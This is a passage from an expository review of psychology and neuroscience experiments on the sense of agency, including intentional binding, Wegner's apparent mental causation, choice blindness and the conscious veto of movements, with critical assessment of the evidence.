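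Bertoni and colleagues propose that the rhythm opens and closes communication between brain areas, and so affects how predictions combine with sensations. They also recorded EEG from healthy volunteers who controlled a device with their brain activity, and found that similar rhythms before the movement correlated with ratings of agency and with changes in how motor areas communicated with other regions. The order of events shows that the brain's state before a movement can help settle an ambiguous judgement afterwards, but not that the rhythm carried a prediction. The rhythm might instead reflect how ready the cortex was to take in any sensation.

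### Drawing an action and its effect together

Asking people whether they caused something sounds odd in ordinary circumstances, and their answers may reflect what they think they ought to say. Researchers have therefore looked for a measure that does not involve asking about control.

The best-known experiment is reported in *Voluntary action and conscious awareness* (Haggard, Clark and Kalogeras, 2002). Nine people watched a Libet clock and reported when an event occurred. In the baseline blocks there was only one event, such as a tone or a key press they made when they chose. In other blocks a tone followed the press by 250 ms, and people reported the time of one or the other. The experimenters also replaced the press with an involuntary hand twitch, caused by a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex, or with the click of a pulse that caused no movement. The table shows the change from baseline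 in milliseconds, with negative numbers for events that people judged to be earlier than at baseline.

| First event | Shift of the first event | Shift of the tone | Change in the interval between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary key press | +15 | −46 | −61 |
| Involuntary twitch | −27 | +31 | +58 |
| Click without movement | −7 | −8 | −1 |

People judged a voluntary press to be later and its tone earlier, which brought the two about 61 ms closer together. Haggard and colleagues named this intentional binding. When the movement was an involuntary twitch, it and the tone seemed further apart. In a second experiment, with twelve students, the tone shifted towards the press by 97 ms when the delay was always 250 ms, but by only 11 ms when it was always 650 ms. The shift was also smaller when the delay varied unpredictably. Noel and colleagues found that intention and movement also seemed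 closer together in time to the man with the implant.

Binding seems to depend on both predicting an outcome and perceiving it. In 2008 James Moore and Patrick Haggard varied how likely a press was to produce a tone. According to Haggard's summary, when a tone was likely, people's reports of when they pressed shifted towards the expected tone even on trials where none came, so a prediction must have caused the shift. When a tone was less likely, the reports shifted only on trials where it sounded, so the tone must have changed the perceived time of a press that was already over. Cue integration would explain this if the brain relies on predictions when they are good and on outcomes when they are not.

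Pryke and colleagues tried to influence the two sources separately by passing a weak electric current through the scalp. They expected stimulation of the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region linked to choosing between actions, to strengthen binding when people chose freely which key to press. They expected stimulation of the left temporoparietal junction, a region linked to detecting mismatches, to weaken binding, especially after bad outcomes. Each of the 104 volunteers had one session of real stimulation at one of the two sites and one session of sham stimulation. After each key press, they heard the sound of a cash machine if they had won points or a klaxon if they had lost points.

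The prospective effect did not appear, as binding did not differ reliably between free choices (77 ms) and instructed ones (72 ms). The outcome had a larger effect, with binding of 87 ms after a win and 62 ms after a loss. Because the sounds came at random, participants could not have predicted which one they would hear, so this difference must have arisen after the press.

Stimulation did not separate the two sources either. Binding was stronger when the prefrontal site was stimulated than when the temporoparietal site was (91 against 55 ms), but neither site differed significantly from its sham sessions. Stimulating either region widened the gap between wins and losses when people timed the sound. Pryke and colleagues suggest that a choice between two meaningless keys may have been too trivial to affect the sense of agency. If so, the experiment is poor evidence about the prospective part.

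### Does binding need an intention?

Unlike the key press, the twitch in the 2002 experiment was unintended and unpredictable, and people had no reason to think that it caused the tone. Marc Buehner and Gruffydd Humphreys reported in 2009 that intentional actions produce binding only when they cause the second event. In 2012 Buehner found binding when a machine was the cause. In 2015 he repeated the original experiment with a machine that pressed the key and again found binding, though it was weaker than for voluntary presses. Buehner concluded that binding comes from perceiving a cause and its effect, whether or not anyone intended it.

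Keisuke Suzuki and colleagues tested this in virtual reality in 2019. People pressed a virtual button, kept still while watching a recording of their own hand pressing it, or saw the button go down by itself. As NeuroBanter's *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019) explains, people watching the recording still saw the hand and felt a vibration as the button went down. They lacked only the intention and the sensation of their limb moving. Binding was as strong for the recorded hand as for a real press, although people reported less control over the recorded hand.

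Gutzeit, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Intentional Binding*, separated binding from the feeling of responsibility. In their first experiment, 40 people pressed a key that turned a picture yellow, or watched a picture appear and change colour. They then held down a key for as long as they thought the delay before the colour change had lasted. They underestimated the delay by 149 ms after pressing and by 79 ms after watching, and this larger underestimate after pressing is the usual binding effect.

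In the second experiment, another 40 people always pressed a key. In one condition, the press turned a white picture yellow. In the other, the pictures had been changing colour at random all along, so the change after the press looked as if it would have happened anyway. People felt responsible only in the first condition, but they underestimated the delay by about the same amount in both (131 and 143 ms). The data were about seven times as likely if the condition had no effect on binding as if it had an effect of the usual size. Among the ten people who felt least responsible for the random changes, responsibility ratings averaged 90% in the first condition and 5% in the second, with no sign of a difference in binding.

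This is strong evidence that binding does not track how responsible people feel, but weaker evidence about intention, because people pressed the key deliberately in both conditions.

*No Evidence in Favour of the Existence of 'Intentional' Binding* (Kong, Aberkane and colleagues, 2023) addressed intention more directly. Volunteers pressed a key themselves, had the experimenter push their finger down on it, or observed two events without acting. A cross disappeared from the screen to signal that the first event was coming, which made that event similarly predictable in all three conditions. The second event was a tone in one experiment and a light bulb switching on in the other, with 43 people in each.

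In *Intentional binding*, Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024) defend the traditional view. They ran three versions of Suzuki's experiment with 26 people each, the last of which closely followed the original. The table gives average estimates of the delay in milliseconds for both sets of experiments. The true delays averaged about 450 ms, so only the differences within a row matter.

| Experiment | Voluntary press | Press without intention | No press by a hand |
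|---|---|---|---|
| Kong, tone | 287 | 303 (experimenter pushed the finger) | 336 |
| Kong, light bulb | 245 | 238 (experimenter pushed the finger) | 274 |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, first | 271 | 335 (recorded hand) | 308 |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, second | 315 | 351 (recorded hand) | 346 |
| Wiesing and Zimmermann, third | 378 | 410 (recorded hand) | 411 |

In every row, people judged the delay to be shorter after a voluntary press than when no hand pressed anything. The two groups' results differ in the middle column. Estimates after a press without intention were similar to those after a voluntary press in Kong's experiments, but similar to or longer than those with no press in Wiesing and Zimmermann's.

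Both results could be right if the sensation of moving is what shortens the interval. Kong's volunteers felt their finger go down when the experimenter pushed it, whereas Wiesing and Zimmermann's volunteers kept still and only saw a hand. The voluntary press in the virtual-reality experiments therefore differed from the recorded one in sensation as well as intention. This does not explain Suzuki's result, in which seeing a hand was enough to shorten the interval. Wiesing and Zimmermann first suspected that people's estimates in Suzuki's study had drifted towards the average delay and hidden a difference, but their own data did not support this. They tentatively suggest instead that the older study tracked people's hands less precisely.

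Kong's null result is also less decisive than the preprint's title suggests. With tones, the comparison between voluntary and passive presses was inconclusive. With the light bulb, the evidence favoured no difference (a Bayes factor of 0.15), but by the researchers' own check it counts as substantial only against effects on a scale of about 57 ms or more. The differences in Wiesing and Zimmermann's second and third experiments were 36 and 32 ms. An intention could therefore add modestly to binding without being detected in Kong's data, although voluntary presses with the light bulb produced slightly longer estimates, whereas stronger binding would shorten them.

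Other defences concede more. Haggard cites a meta-analysis that found binding when people watch someone else act, but significantly less than when they act themselves. Gutzeit and colleagues mention the proposal that agency is a special case of causation, in which the cause is one's own action. On that view binding would still be related to agency, but researchers could not use it to distinguish the feeling of control from the perception of any other cause.

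Some research has used binding as a measure of agency. Studies have found, for example, that binding is weaker when people act under coercion, which Haggard takes as support for the importance of choice. But if binding reflects perceived causation or the sensations of movement, this finding may be poor evidence of how much control people felt.

Binding is an especially doubtful measure for individuals. The conference abstract *Intentional binding: unintentional artifact?* reports that 15 of 35 people in one dataset and 11 of 20 in another showed a shift in the wrong direction for the action or the outcome, although the group averages looked normal. Wiesing and Zimmermann also cite evidence that binding measured with a clock does not correlate with binding measured by estimating delays, so they may not measure the same thing.

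Recordings of brain activity have not yet shown what binding reflects. Ulloa, Vastano and colleagues, in *Motor beta oscillations contribute to the temporal binding effect*, recorded EEG from 28 people who lifted a finger on cue and then estimated the delay before a tone. Their estimates were shorter on trials in which the beta rhythm over the motor cortex weakened less. An earlier study, using a different task, had linked stronger binding to greater weakening of the same rhythm. Ulloa and colleagues also measured binding as the raw error in each estimate. *The sense of agency in near and far space* objects to this practice, because binding is by definition a difference from a baseline, and an estimate can be too short for reasons unrelated to having acted.

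## Is the sense of agency constructed after the action?

The experiments on the feeling of control suggest that it depends partly on what happens after a movement. Daniel Wegner went further, arguing that people never perceive their own will at work, and that the feeling of having willed an act is a conclusion they draw by comparing their thoughts with what they then did. *Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999) presented this theory and its best-known experiment.

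### Thought, action and the link between them

Wegner and Wheatley ask readers to imagine looking at a tree in a park on a windless day. You think a certain branch is about to move, and it does. You look away, look back and think it will move again, and it does. You would probably begin to feel that you were moving the branch. Wegner and Wheatley think that people likewise have an idea of what their own arm will do, see the arm do it, and infer that the idea caused the movement.

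On their theory, people draw this inference when three conditions hold:

1. Priority: the thought comes shortly before the action. If the branch had moved first, the thought would only have been a memory of the movement.
2. Consistency: the thought fits the action. Someone who thinks about the branch and then sees a nearby chicken drop to its knees does not feel responsible for the chicken.
3. Exclusivity: the action has no other apparent cause. The feeling would disappear if a lumberjack were pushing the branch.

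Nobody had measured how soon before the action the thought must come, so Wegner and Wheatley made rough estimates. An ambiguous drawing flips from one interpretation to the other about every three seconds, which may be how long a thought lasts before the mind wanders. Short-term memory gives a longer limit of about 30 seconds. A plan made last week therefore produces no feeling of will unless it comes back to mind. In their example, a woman imagines emptying a bowl of soup over her boss's head, then forgets about it. If she did it days later at a quiet dinner party, she would not feel that she had willed it.

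In their model, one unconscious process produces the thought and another produces the action. The two processes may or may not be connected, but the person is aware only of a thought followed by a fitting action. Similarly, a falling barometer comes before a storm without causing it, because a change in the weather causes both. Aarts (2005) and two co-workers, including Wegner, took the idea from David Hume, who held that people never observe causation itself. If he was right, the feeling of causing something is always an inference.

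### Acting without the feeling of will

The theory predicts that people can do things without feeling that they are doing them if one of the three conditions fails. Wegner and Wheatley found many examples in motor automatisms. The best known is the Ouija board, on which several people rest their fingers on a pointer that slides from letter to letter and spells out messages, though none of them feels that they are moving it.

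Dowsers have a similar experience when they look for water with a forked stick. Slight movements of the wrists put pressure on the stick until it suddenly flips up or down. The dowser can't connect the flip with anything he meant to do, so consistency fails and the stick seems to move by itself. A weight hanging from a hand-held chain is just as confusing, because moving the hand one way makes the weight swing the other way.

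Exclusivity seems to fail in facilitated communication, a technique in which a helper steadies the hand of a person with a communication disorder at a keyboard. Tests showed that all the typed messages came from the helpers, who sincerely believed that the other person was writing them. Wegner and Valerie Fuller reproduced the effect with students. Each student rested their fingers under those of a confederate (an assistant posing as another volunteer) on "yes" and "no" keys, and tried to sense the confederate's unconscious movements in response to easy questions. The confederate heard no questions, so the students must have used their own knowledge to answer 87% of them correctly, but they gave the confederate 37% of the credit.

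These cases are good evidence that people can act voluntarily without feeling that they do, but poor evidence that thoughts have no effect on actions. The hanging weight tends to swing the way its holder expects, especially if the holder tries to prevent it, and the typed words come from the helper's own ideas. In both cases a thought seems to influence a movement without the person noticing.

### The I Spy experiment

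Wegner and Wheatley also wanted to produce the opposite error, a feeling of will without the action. They paired each of 51 students with a confederate. The two sat facing each other with their fingertips on a 12-centimetre square board fixed to a computer mouse. Together they moved the board in slow circles, which moved a cursor over a picture of about 50 small toys from the children's book *I Spy*.

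After about 30 seconds, the student heard ten seconds of music, a signal for the pair to stop the cursor within the next few seconds. Both then marked a point on a line running from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", and the experimenters converted each mark to a score from 0 to 100.

The student also heard words through the headphones, supposedly as a distraction. On four trials, the confederate heard secret instructions to steer the cursor to a particular toy, such as the swan, and stop there midway through the student's music. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. On the other trials, the confederate let the student decide where to stop.

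Students rated the forced stops as 52% intended on average. Ratings were higher when students had heard the word one or five seconds before the stop, and lower when they had heard it 30 seconds before or one second after. This pattern was statistically significant (F(1, 47) = 5.00, p < 0.05). To check that the students had not helped steer towards the toy, Wegner and Wheatley looked at the free stops. Students stopped 7.60 cm from a toy when they had heard its name and 7.83 cm from it when the word named something not in the picture, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

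The statistical support is thin. The confederates often failed to force the stop, for example because the cursor was too far from the toy, so only 27 to 40 of the 51 students supplied a usable rating at each timing, and only eight supplied one at all four.

It is also unclear whether the students were mistaken. The music was their cue to stop within seconds, so they did intend to stop at about that time, and the confederate determined only exactly when and where. A rating in the middle of the scale may therefore have been fairly accurate. On the free stops, which were the students' own, the average rating was only 56%. The students seem to have regarded every stop as a joint action, and the words changed how they divided the credit.

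Later experiments tested the priority principle with other tasks. In one by Aarts and co-workers, people tried to stop a square moving across a screen, knowing that the computer might stop it instead. They took more credit for the stop if the experimenters had first prompted them to think of the place where the square stopped. Pronin, Wegner and colleagues found in *Everyday Magical Powers* (2006) that people were more likely to believe they had harmed someone with a voodoo hex if they had first been led to think badly of the victim. Spectators at a basketball-shooting session likewise felt more responsible for a player's success after having positive thoughts about it. These results support the principle, but the hexing and spectating experiments are weaker evidence about ordinary action because neither activity involves moving one's own body.

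Wegner and Wheatley also cited the psychologist Ellen Langer's earlier work on the illusion of control, in which people overestimate their influence on chance events. Part of that evidence has since weakened. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected to confirm that merely having a choice makes people feel more likely to get a good outcome, but in their preregistered experiments it rarely did. Where it seemed to, some people had already believed that the identical options differed.

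### Four claims that go by the name of postdiction

Suppose Ruth takes a blue mug from the office cupboard and says, "I decided on the blue one." There are four ways in which her statement could be a product of what happened afterwards:

- Shifted time: she did decide, but not at the moment she would report.
- Inferred authorship: she concludes that she brought the act about because it fits what she was thinking, and she would have concluded the same if someone else had steered her hand.
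- Altered option: she had settled on the green mug, or on none in particular, and now sincerely believes that she had chosen the blue one.
- Missing intention: she reached into the cupboard absent-mindedly, and the decision she reports never took place.

The experiments with delayed beeps and magnetic pulses moved the reported time of an intention, which supports the claim that people can misjudge when they formed it. The I Spy experiment and studies of facilitated communication support the claim that people infer whether they caused an action. Only a third claim, that no intention preceded the act, would mean that the agent was wrong to think she had one.

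### Choosing a circle before it turns red

In *A Simple Task Uncovers a Postdictive Illusion of Choice*, Adam Bear and Paul Bloom (2016) tested whether a later event can change which option people think they chose. They showed people five white circles and asked them to choose one silently, as fast as they could. Between 50 and 1,000 ms later, a computer turned one of the circles red at random. People then reported whether they had chosen the red circle, chosen another one, or not had time to choose.

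If participants had chosen a circle before one turned red, they should have picked the red one 20% of the time. Bear writes in Scientific American's *What Neuroscience Says about Free Will* that when a circle turned red very quickly, participants claimed to have picked it more than 30% of the time. The excess shrank with longer delays, which a general habit of answering "yes" would not explain.

Confused participants pressing "yes" and "no" at random could still have raised the figure from 20% towards 50%. Bear and Bloom therefore ran a version with two circles of different colours, followed by a third circle in one of those colours, so that random answers would give 50%. Why Evolution Is True's *Bear and Bloom* (2016) reports that claimed matches reached 63% at short delays and fell as the delay increased (p = 0.002).

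By these figures, most of the choices were unaffected. If a share $q$ of the claimed choices went to the red circle because it turned red, and the rest were independent of the colour change, the success rate is $q + 0.2(1 - q)$. A rate of 30% gives $q$ = 0.125, or one claimed choice in eight. The same calculation with two colours gives about one in four.

Bear and Bloom attribute the effect to a delay in becoming conscious of the colour change. Suppose a circle turns red at 50 ms and the change draws a person's attention before she is aware of it. She chooses that circle at 150 ms but becomes aware of the red only at 250 ms, so she wrongly believes that she chose before the change.

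She might also have been more willing to count a half-formed choice when it matched the red circle. If she was only leaning towards a circle when one turned red on 100 trials, she would have been leaning towards the red one on 20 of them, on average. If she counted all 20 as real choices but said she ran out of time on 33 of the other 80, she would claim to have chosen the red circle on 20 of the remaining 67 trials, or about 30%.

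An experiment from Zhejiang University counts against this possibility. In *The postdictive effect of choice reflects the modulation of attention on choice*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2020) showed 25 students two white circles that changed colour at the same moment, one of them to red. At the shortest delay, students reported running out of time on 38% of trials, so they had plenty of opportunity to discard the failures, but the bias towards red disappeared. When the experimenters repeated the task with 25 new students and flashed two white bars around the red circle as it changed, the bias returned (p = 0.001). They concluded that a sudden change attracts attention and so sways a choice still in progress.

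Bear and Bloom acknowledged another explanation, that people chose in time but a later event overwrote their barely formed memory of the choice. Shen and colleagues reject it because they think a memory error would have biased people towards the *other* circle when the bars flashed around it, and no such bias appeared. But their own explanation also predicts this bias, since the bars should have attracted attention. They suggest that the students' interest in red cancelled the bias out. The same suggestion would explain why a memory error produced no bias, so the experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

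The two explanations differ in what people got wrong, though the Why Evolution Is True post calls this "a distinction without much difference". If the red circle attracted the choice, people were mistaken about when they chose and what influenced them. If it overwrote a memory, they had made a choice of their own and were aware of it, and only the later report was wrong. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that at such short intervals there may be no fact about which happened, because no observation by the person or anyone else could tell them apart.

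Bear himself thinks the illusion may apply only to quick choices made without much thought. An earlier experiment, cited by Wegner and Wheatley, also concerned a quick choice. Magnetic pulses over one side of the motor cortex made people more likely to move the index finger of the opposite hand, but they still felt they were freely choosing which finger to move. They could have made a choice even though they were unaware that the pulses influenced it.

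### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues reported a more dramatic case in which the chosen option was altered. They showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but three times used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. According to *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, people noticed immediately on only 13% of these trials. On the others, they usually explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness, and researchers have since found it with tastes, smells and moral opinions.

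In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson and co-workers compared the reasons people gave for choosing a face with the reasons they gave when it had been swapped for one they hadn't chosen, and found very few differences in wording. One interpretation is that people also make up their reasons for real choices on the spot. But we would expect similar wording even if participants had good reasons for their real choices, because in both cases they were describing what was attractive about the face in front of them.

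People may also have noticed more swaps than they admitted. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's digest that interviews afterwards had ruled out the possibility that they were simply afraid to mention them. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues concluded the opposite in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). In two experiments, they had 64 people choose between pictures on a screen. They swapped the chosen picture on eight of 30 trials and showed the replacement for five seconds while measuring pupil width. Afterwards they told people that some pictures had been swapped and asked them to identify which ones.

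People often failed to mention swaps that they could later point out. Their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported anything, and swaps between clearly different pictures were easier to detect. Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people notice the swaps and keep quiet. It is strong evidence against treating silence as proof that someone missed a swap. But pupils widen with surprise, which people may feel without knowing its cause, and people who have just learned that there were swaps may work out where they must have been.

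Choice blindness is not evidence of a missing intention, even if it is as common as Johansson believes. The participants did choose a face, and the experimenters knew which one. They then forgot their choice, did not pay attention to the photograph or were unwilling to object.

### Decisions that may never have happened

Simone Kühn and Marcel Brass came closer to showing a missing intention in *Retrospective construction of the judgement of free choice* (2009). They used the stop-signal task, in which people press a key as soon as something appears on a screen but must hold back if a signal follows. When the signal comes late, people often press anyway because the movement is already under way. Kühn and Brass added trials on which people could freely decide whether to press, and asked them whether they had pressed intentionally or had failed to stop.

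Reaction times can be used to check people's answers. If the signal appears 200 ms after the stimulus and the person presses at 300 ms, she has had only 100 ms to notice the signal, decide and move, which is too little. Some of the presses that people described as intentional had reaction times that strongly suggested they were failures to stop. In a second experiment, the number of such mistakes varied with how much people's own intentions had been involved in planning the action.

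If the reaction times are a good guide, these people reported decisions that they had not made. But they had agreed to press the key when the stimulus appeared, and the press carried out that intention. They lacked a fresh decision to go ahead after the signal. The result supports a missing intention only in this narrower sense, and only for some presses. Brass did not take findings like this to refute free will, as shown by the title of a later article with Furstenberg and Mele, *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will*.

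Invented explanations are easiest to see in split-brain patients, who have had the main bundle of fibres connecting the brain's hemispheres cut to treat severe epilepsy. Anything these patients see to the left of where they are looking reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient known as P.S. a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, and asked him to point to related pictures. His left hand chose a shovel and his right hand a chicken. When asked why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

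P.S.'s speaking hemisphere had not seen the snow, so it could not have known why his left hand chose the shovel. Wegner and Wheatley cite research on such patients as evidence that people can claim an earlier intention for something they could only have understood afterwards. P.S. gave the wrong reason without hesitation, though his left hand's choice did have a sensible cause, the snow scene his right hemisphere had seen. The case shows that a person can fluently invent a reason, but it does not show how often people with intact brains need to, because connected hemispheres normally share such information.

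### Does a feeling that can be fooled always mislead?

The feeling of will could be an inference and still usually be right, because thoughts that come just before fitting actions usually help to cause them. A car's fuel gauge also works indirectly, through a float that moves a needle. The needle is wrong if the float sticks, but otherwise it shows how much petrol is in the tank.

Wegner and Wheatley concede that the apparent and real causes of action probably match some of the time, and that the feeling of causing an action can be a sign that the mind is causing it, though not a conclusive one. In *The mind's best trick*, Wegner holds that the feeling "frequently" departs from the actual causes. Nobody has measured how often this happens in everyday life, and the experiments cannot show it, because researchers designed them to produce mistakes.

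The 1999 article nevertheless ends with a stronger claim, that "believing that our conscious thoughts cause our actions is an error". This doesn't follow from the theory. Someone could accept that people infer their own agency from priority, consistency and exclusivity, and still hold that conscious thoughts often help cause actions. To rule that out, Wegner and Wheatley need separate evidence that the causes of behaviour are always unconscious. They rely partly on Libet's finding that the RP starts before W, but this supports their claim only if the start of the RP marks a decision.

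Critics also object that the illusions arise when the evidence is unusually ambiguous, as when two people share one mouse, a circle changes colour within a quarter of a second, or a stranger performs a card trick. Wegner and Wheatley made the cause of the stops ambiguous on purpose, and can reasonably reply that psychologists study visual illusions because the mistakes reveal how vision works when it is accurate. If the timing of a word changes how much people feel they intended a stop, timing probably contributes to the feeling in ordinary cases too. This supports the claim that the feeling depends on inference, but leaves open how often the inference is correct.

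The claim that the sense of agency is constructed after the action also needs qualifying. Wegner's priority principle requires a thought before the act, so even on his theory only the connection between the two is added later. Other evidence indicates that part of the feeling itself arises earlier. Hidden arrows that made an action easier to select increased people's sense of control, and an expected tone shifted the reported time of a key press even when the tone did not sound. The interrupted typists could also name a word they had not yet typed.

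Wegner and Wheatley argued that signals from the motor system can't fully explain the feeling of will, because people also feel that they will purely mental acts, such as concentrating, which involve no movement for the brain to predict or sense through the muscles. They also proposed that people feel their will most strongly when they deliberate because slow, effortful thinking gives thoughts time to become conscious before the action, and so gives people more to base the inference on. Someone who believes that conscious deliberation guides action would expect the same pattern, so it doesn't favor either view.

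## Can a conscious intention cause or stop an action?

An intention that people notice only 200 ms before they move could still help to cause or prevent the movement. People's mistakes about what they have caused do not show that they never cause anything. To show that conscious intentions do nothing, a sceptic needs evidence about their effects, and Libet thought the evidence favoured one effect, stopping a movement.

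Libet's main evidence for a conscious veto was that people could cancel a prearranged movement after a large RP had built up. Mele has objected that the experimenters had told these people in advance to cancel, so they knew they would not move and could have got ready to move without ever intending to. If so, the experiment shows that a large RP can end without a movement, but not that anyone vetoed an intention.

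### A duel with a computer

A better test would tell people to stop while they were preparing a self-timed movement. Schultze-Kraft (2016) describes such an experiment, which he ran with John-Dylan Haynes and others, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*. Ten volunteers sat with one foot just in front of a pedal. A green light started each trial, and after two seconds they could press the pedal whenever they liked, unless the light turned red. They earned a bonus for pressing before the light turned red and for waiting longer to press.

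At first the light turned red at random. The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish the 1.2 seconds of EEG before a movement from the 1.2 seconds before a trial began. From then on, a program checked the latest EEG every 10 ms and turned the light red when it detected a readiness potential. In the last stage, the researchers told the volunteers that a computer was trying to predict them and asked them to be unpredictable. The table gives the percentage of trials that ended in each way.

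| Outcome | Random red light | Light triggered by EEG | Light triggered by EEG, volunteers informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed before any red light | 66.5 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Pressed despite a red light | 1.2 | 19.5 | 22.8 |
| Leg muscle active after a red light, but no press | 2.2 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| Red light and no sign of movement | 30.1 | 33.5 | 30.0 |

Volunteers hardly ever moved if the light turned red more than 200 ms before their leg muscle would have become active. If it turned red within those last 200 ms, they started to move but could still avoid pressing the pedal. Once the muscle was active, they usually finished the press. Schultze-Kraft concludes that people reach a point of no return about 200 ms before movement, after which they cannot avoid starting to move but can, for a short time, still avoid finishing.

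On 40% of the trials in the last two stages, the program recorded its prediction but left the light green. Many of these predictions came more than 200 ms before the movement, so the program did detect something early. If the start of the RP made a movement inevitable, people should sometimes have moved several hundred milliseconds after a red light.

The trials with a red light and no movement are harder to interpret. The volunteers may have cancelled a movement, or the program may have responded to a chance fluctuation when nobody was about to move. Such false alarms were likely because the program, as in most decoding studies, was trained only on trials that ended in a movement. An RP-like signal before the red light cannot distinguish the two possibilities, because the program turned the light red only when it detected such a signal.

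Schultze-Kraft therefore looked for another sign of preparation, the weakening of brain rhythms before a movement. He applied a classifier trained on this weakening to the half second before each red light. It scored 58.9% on the unclear trials, compared with 50.5% when the red light came at random and about 65% on trials where people did move. If cancelled movements looked like completed ones and false alarms looked like random moments, slightly more than half of the unclear trials would be cancellations. But with ten volunteers, the true share could be anywhere from under a fifth to nearly all.

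Either way, the experiment counts against the idea that the brain is committed to moving once the RP begins. It does not show when people decide because, as Schultze-Kraft acknowledges, the data are also consistent with people deciding a full second before they move and still being able to revoke the decision.

The 200 ms point of no return may reflect reaction time. People need about 200 ms to react to a stop signal, so a red light that appears 200 ms before a movement takes effect at about the time the movement starts. The brain may therefore be able to cancel a movement until just before it starts. Verbaarschot and colleagues note in *Probing for intentions* that the point of no return in Matsuhashi and Hallett's experiment with tones was only about 130 ms before movement. Schultze-Kraft observes that his figure matches Libet's W and suggests that both may mark the moment of commitment.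 But a reaction time of 200 ms would produce the same figure regardless of when people became aware of their intention.

The point of no return probably also varies from trial to trial. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, a review of related work, therefore concludes that machines should not carry out critical actions as soon as they detect an RP. Acting early would save time but deprive people of the chance to change their minds.

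Knowing about the computer did not help the volunteers hide their intentions. Their RPs looked the same in all three stages, and the program caught them about as often when they tried to be unpredictable. They seem to have had some control over whether they moved but none over the RP, although about a hundred trials each may have been too few to learn to control it.

### Stopping without a signal

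Libet's veto is supposed to come from the person, but the volunteers in the duel stopped because a light turned red. They had decided in advance to obey the light and may not have needed another decision to do so. Schultze-Kraft cites evidence that even stimuli people do not consciously see can start to inhibit a movement. The duel therefore shows that people can cancel a movement after the RP has begun, but not that a conscious decision cancels it. Schultze-Kraft used a light because he thought it unnatural to ask people to decide to move and then immediately change their minds, and because early brain activity might shape a self-generated veto as much as it shapes the movement.

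Brass and Haggard (2007), in *To do or not to do*, studied self-generated vetoes. People in an fMRI scanner pressed a key whenever they chose, but on some trials, which they picked themselves, they held back at the last possible moment. *EEG activations during intentional inhibition of voluntary action* explains that participants used a Libet clock to report when they had felt the urge to press, even if they had not pressed. Brass and Haggard aligned the two kinds of trial to these reported times and found that an area in the middle of the frontal lobes was more active when people prepared a press and cancelled it than when they went through with it. They propose that this area belongs to a control system for withholding intended actions.

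A cancelled press is hard to study because it leaves nothing to observe. Someone who had decided ten seconds earlier to skip that trial could report an urge and not move, just like someone who stopped at the last moment. So the extra activity could reflect the earlier decision, or the effort of remembering to hold back.

The brain areas involved in stopping an action also depend on the task. In *Neural correlates of intentional and stimulus-driven inhibition*, Schel, Kühn and colleagues (2014) gave the same people one task in which they chose whether to hold back and another in which they had to hold back on a signal. According to the review *The What, the When, and the Whether of Intentional Action*, self-chosen stopping in this and similar experiments involved the parietal and lateral prefrontal cortex and the pre-SMA. Locating these areas doesn't show whether the person's awareness contributed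 to the stopping.

In *There Is No Free Won't*, Filevich, Kühn and Haggard (2013) looked for unconscious precursors of a veto. To make inhibition observable, they asked 13 volunteers to delay a key press instead of cancelling it. A coloured cue told them to press as fast as possible, to press after the shortest possible delay, not to press, or to choose freely between pressing fast and delaying. Frequent instructions to press fast and a small payment for speed encouraged them to have the movement ready.

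Before the cue appeared, the voltage at the top of the head was more negative on free trials that ended in a fast press than on those that ended in a slow one. This difference was absent before instructed presses. Filevich and colleagues concluded that unconscious brain activity strongly influences free decisions to hold back.

The evidence for this is modest. The difference between fast and slow free choices was significant in only one of three 50 ms windows (p = 0.024), and would not remain significant after correcting for all three tests. The researchers also classified the slower half of each person's free presses as decisions to delay, which would include presses slowed by wandering attention. They reply that fast and slow presses differed by about 600 ms, far more than ordinary lapses cause. But the researchers did not ask people what they were aware of before the cue, and a volunteer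 who consciously felt ready and therefore chose to press fast would produce the same result.

If future experiments do find reliable precursors of the veto, they would undermine Libet's own account, on which unconscious processes do not determine the decision to veto. Reimer points out in *What does it mean to inhibit an Action?* that critics have long objected to the account's dualism, because Libet treated the veto as something over and above brain activity. *Predict or classify*, which presents a model of spontaneous decisions, keeps the veto without the dualism by treating it as something particular brain networks do. On that view, we would expect brain activity to lead up to a veto, and a veto with precursors would still stop the movement.

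People want conscious control to do more than stop actions. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* argues that doing the right thing sometimes requires a positive action as well as the suppression of bad impulses. If Ruth sees a child fall into a pond, the power to veto her urges is not enough to rescue the child.

### Producing an urge with an electric current

The ideal test of whether an intention starts a movement would be to produce the intention directly and see what follows. Surgeons sometimes come close to this when they stimulate brain tissue with a weak current in an awake patient before removing it, to find out which areas the patient cannot do without.

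In *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation* (1991), Fried, Katz and colleagues stimulated 299 sites on the inner surfaces of the hemispheres in 13 people with epilepsy. Most of the 129 sites that responded produced visible movements. At 15 sites, in four patients, the current produced an urge to move or a sense that a movement was about to happen. At six sites, patients felt a limb moving while it stayed still.

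Raising the current at sites where patients had felt an urge sometimes produced a movement, though not always the one they had felt an urge to make. The movement was often closer to the trunk and occasionally involved a different limb. At other sites, a stronger current produced no movement.

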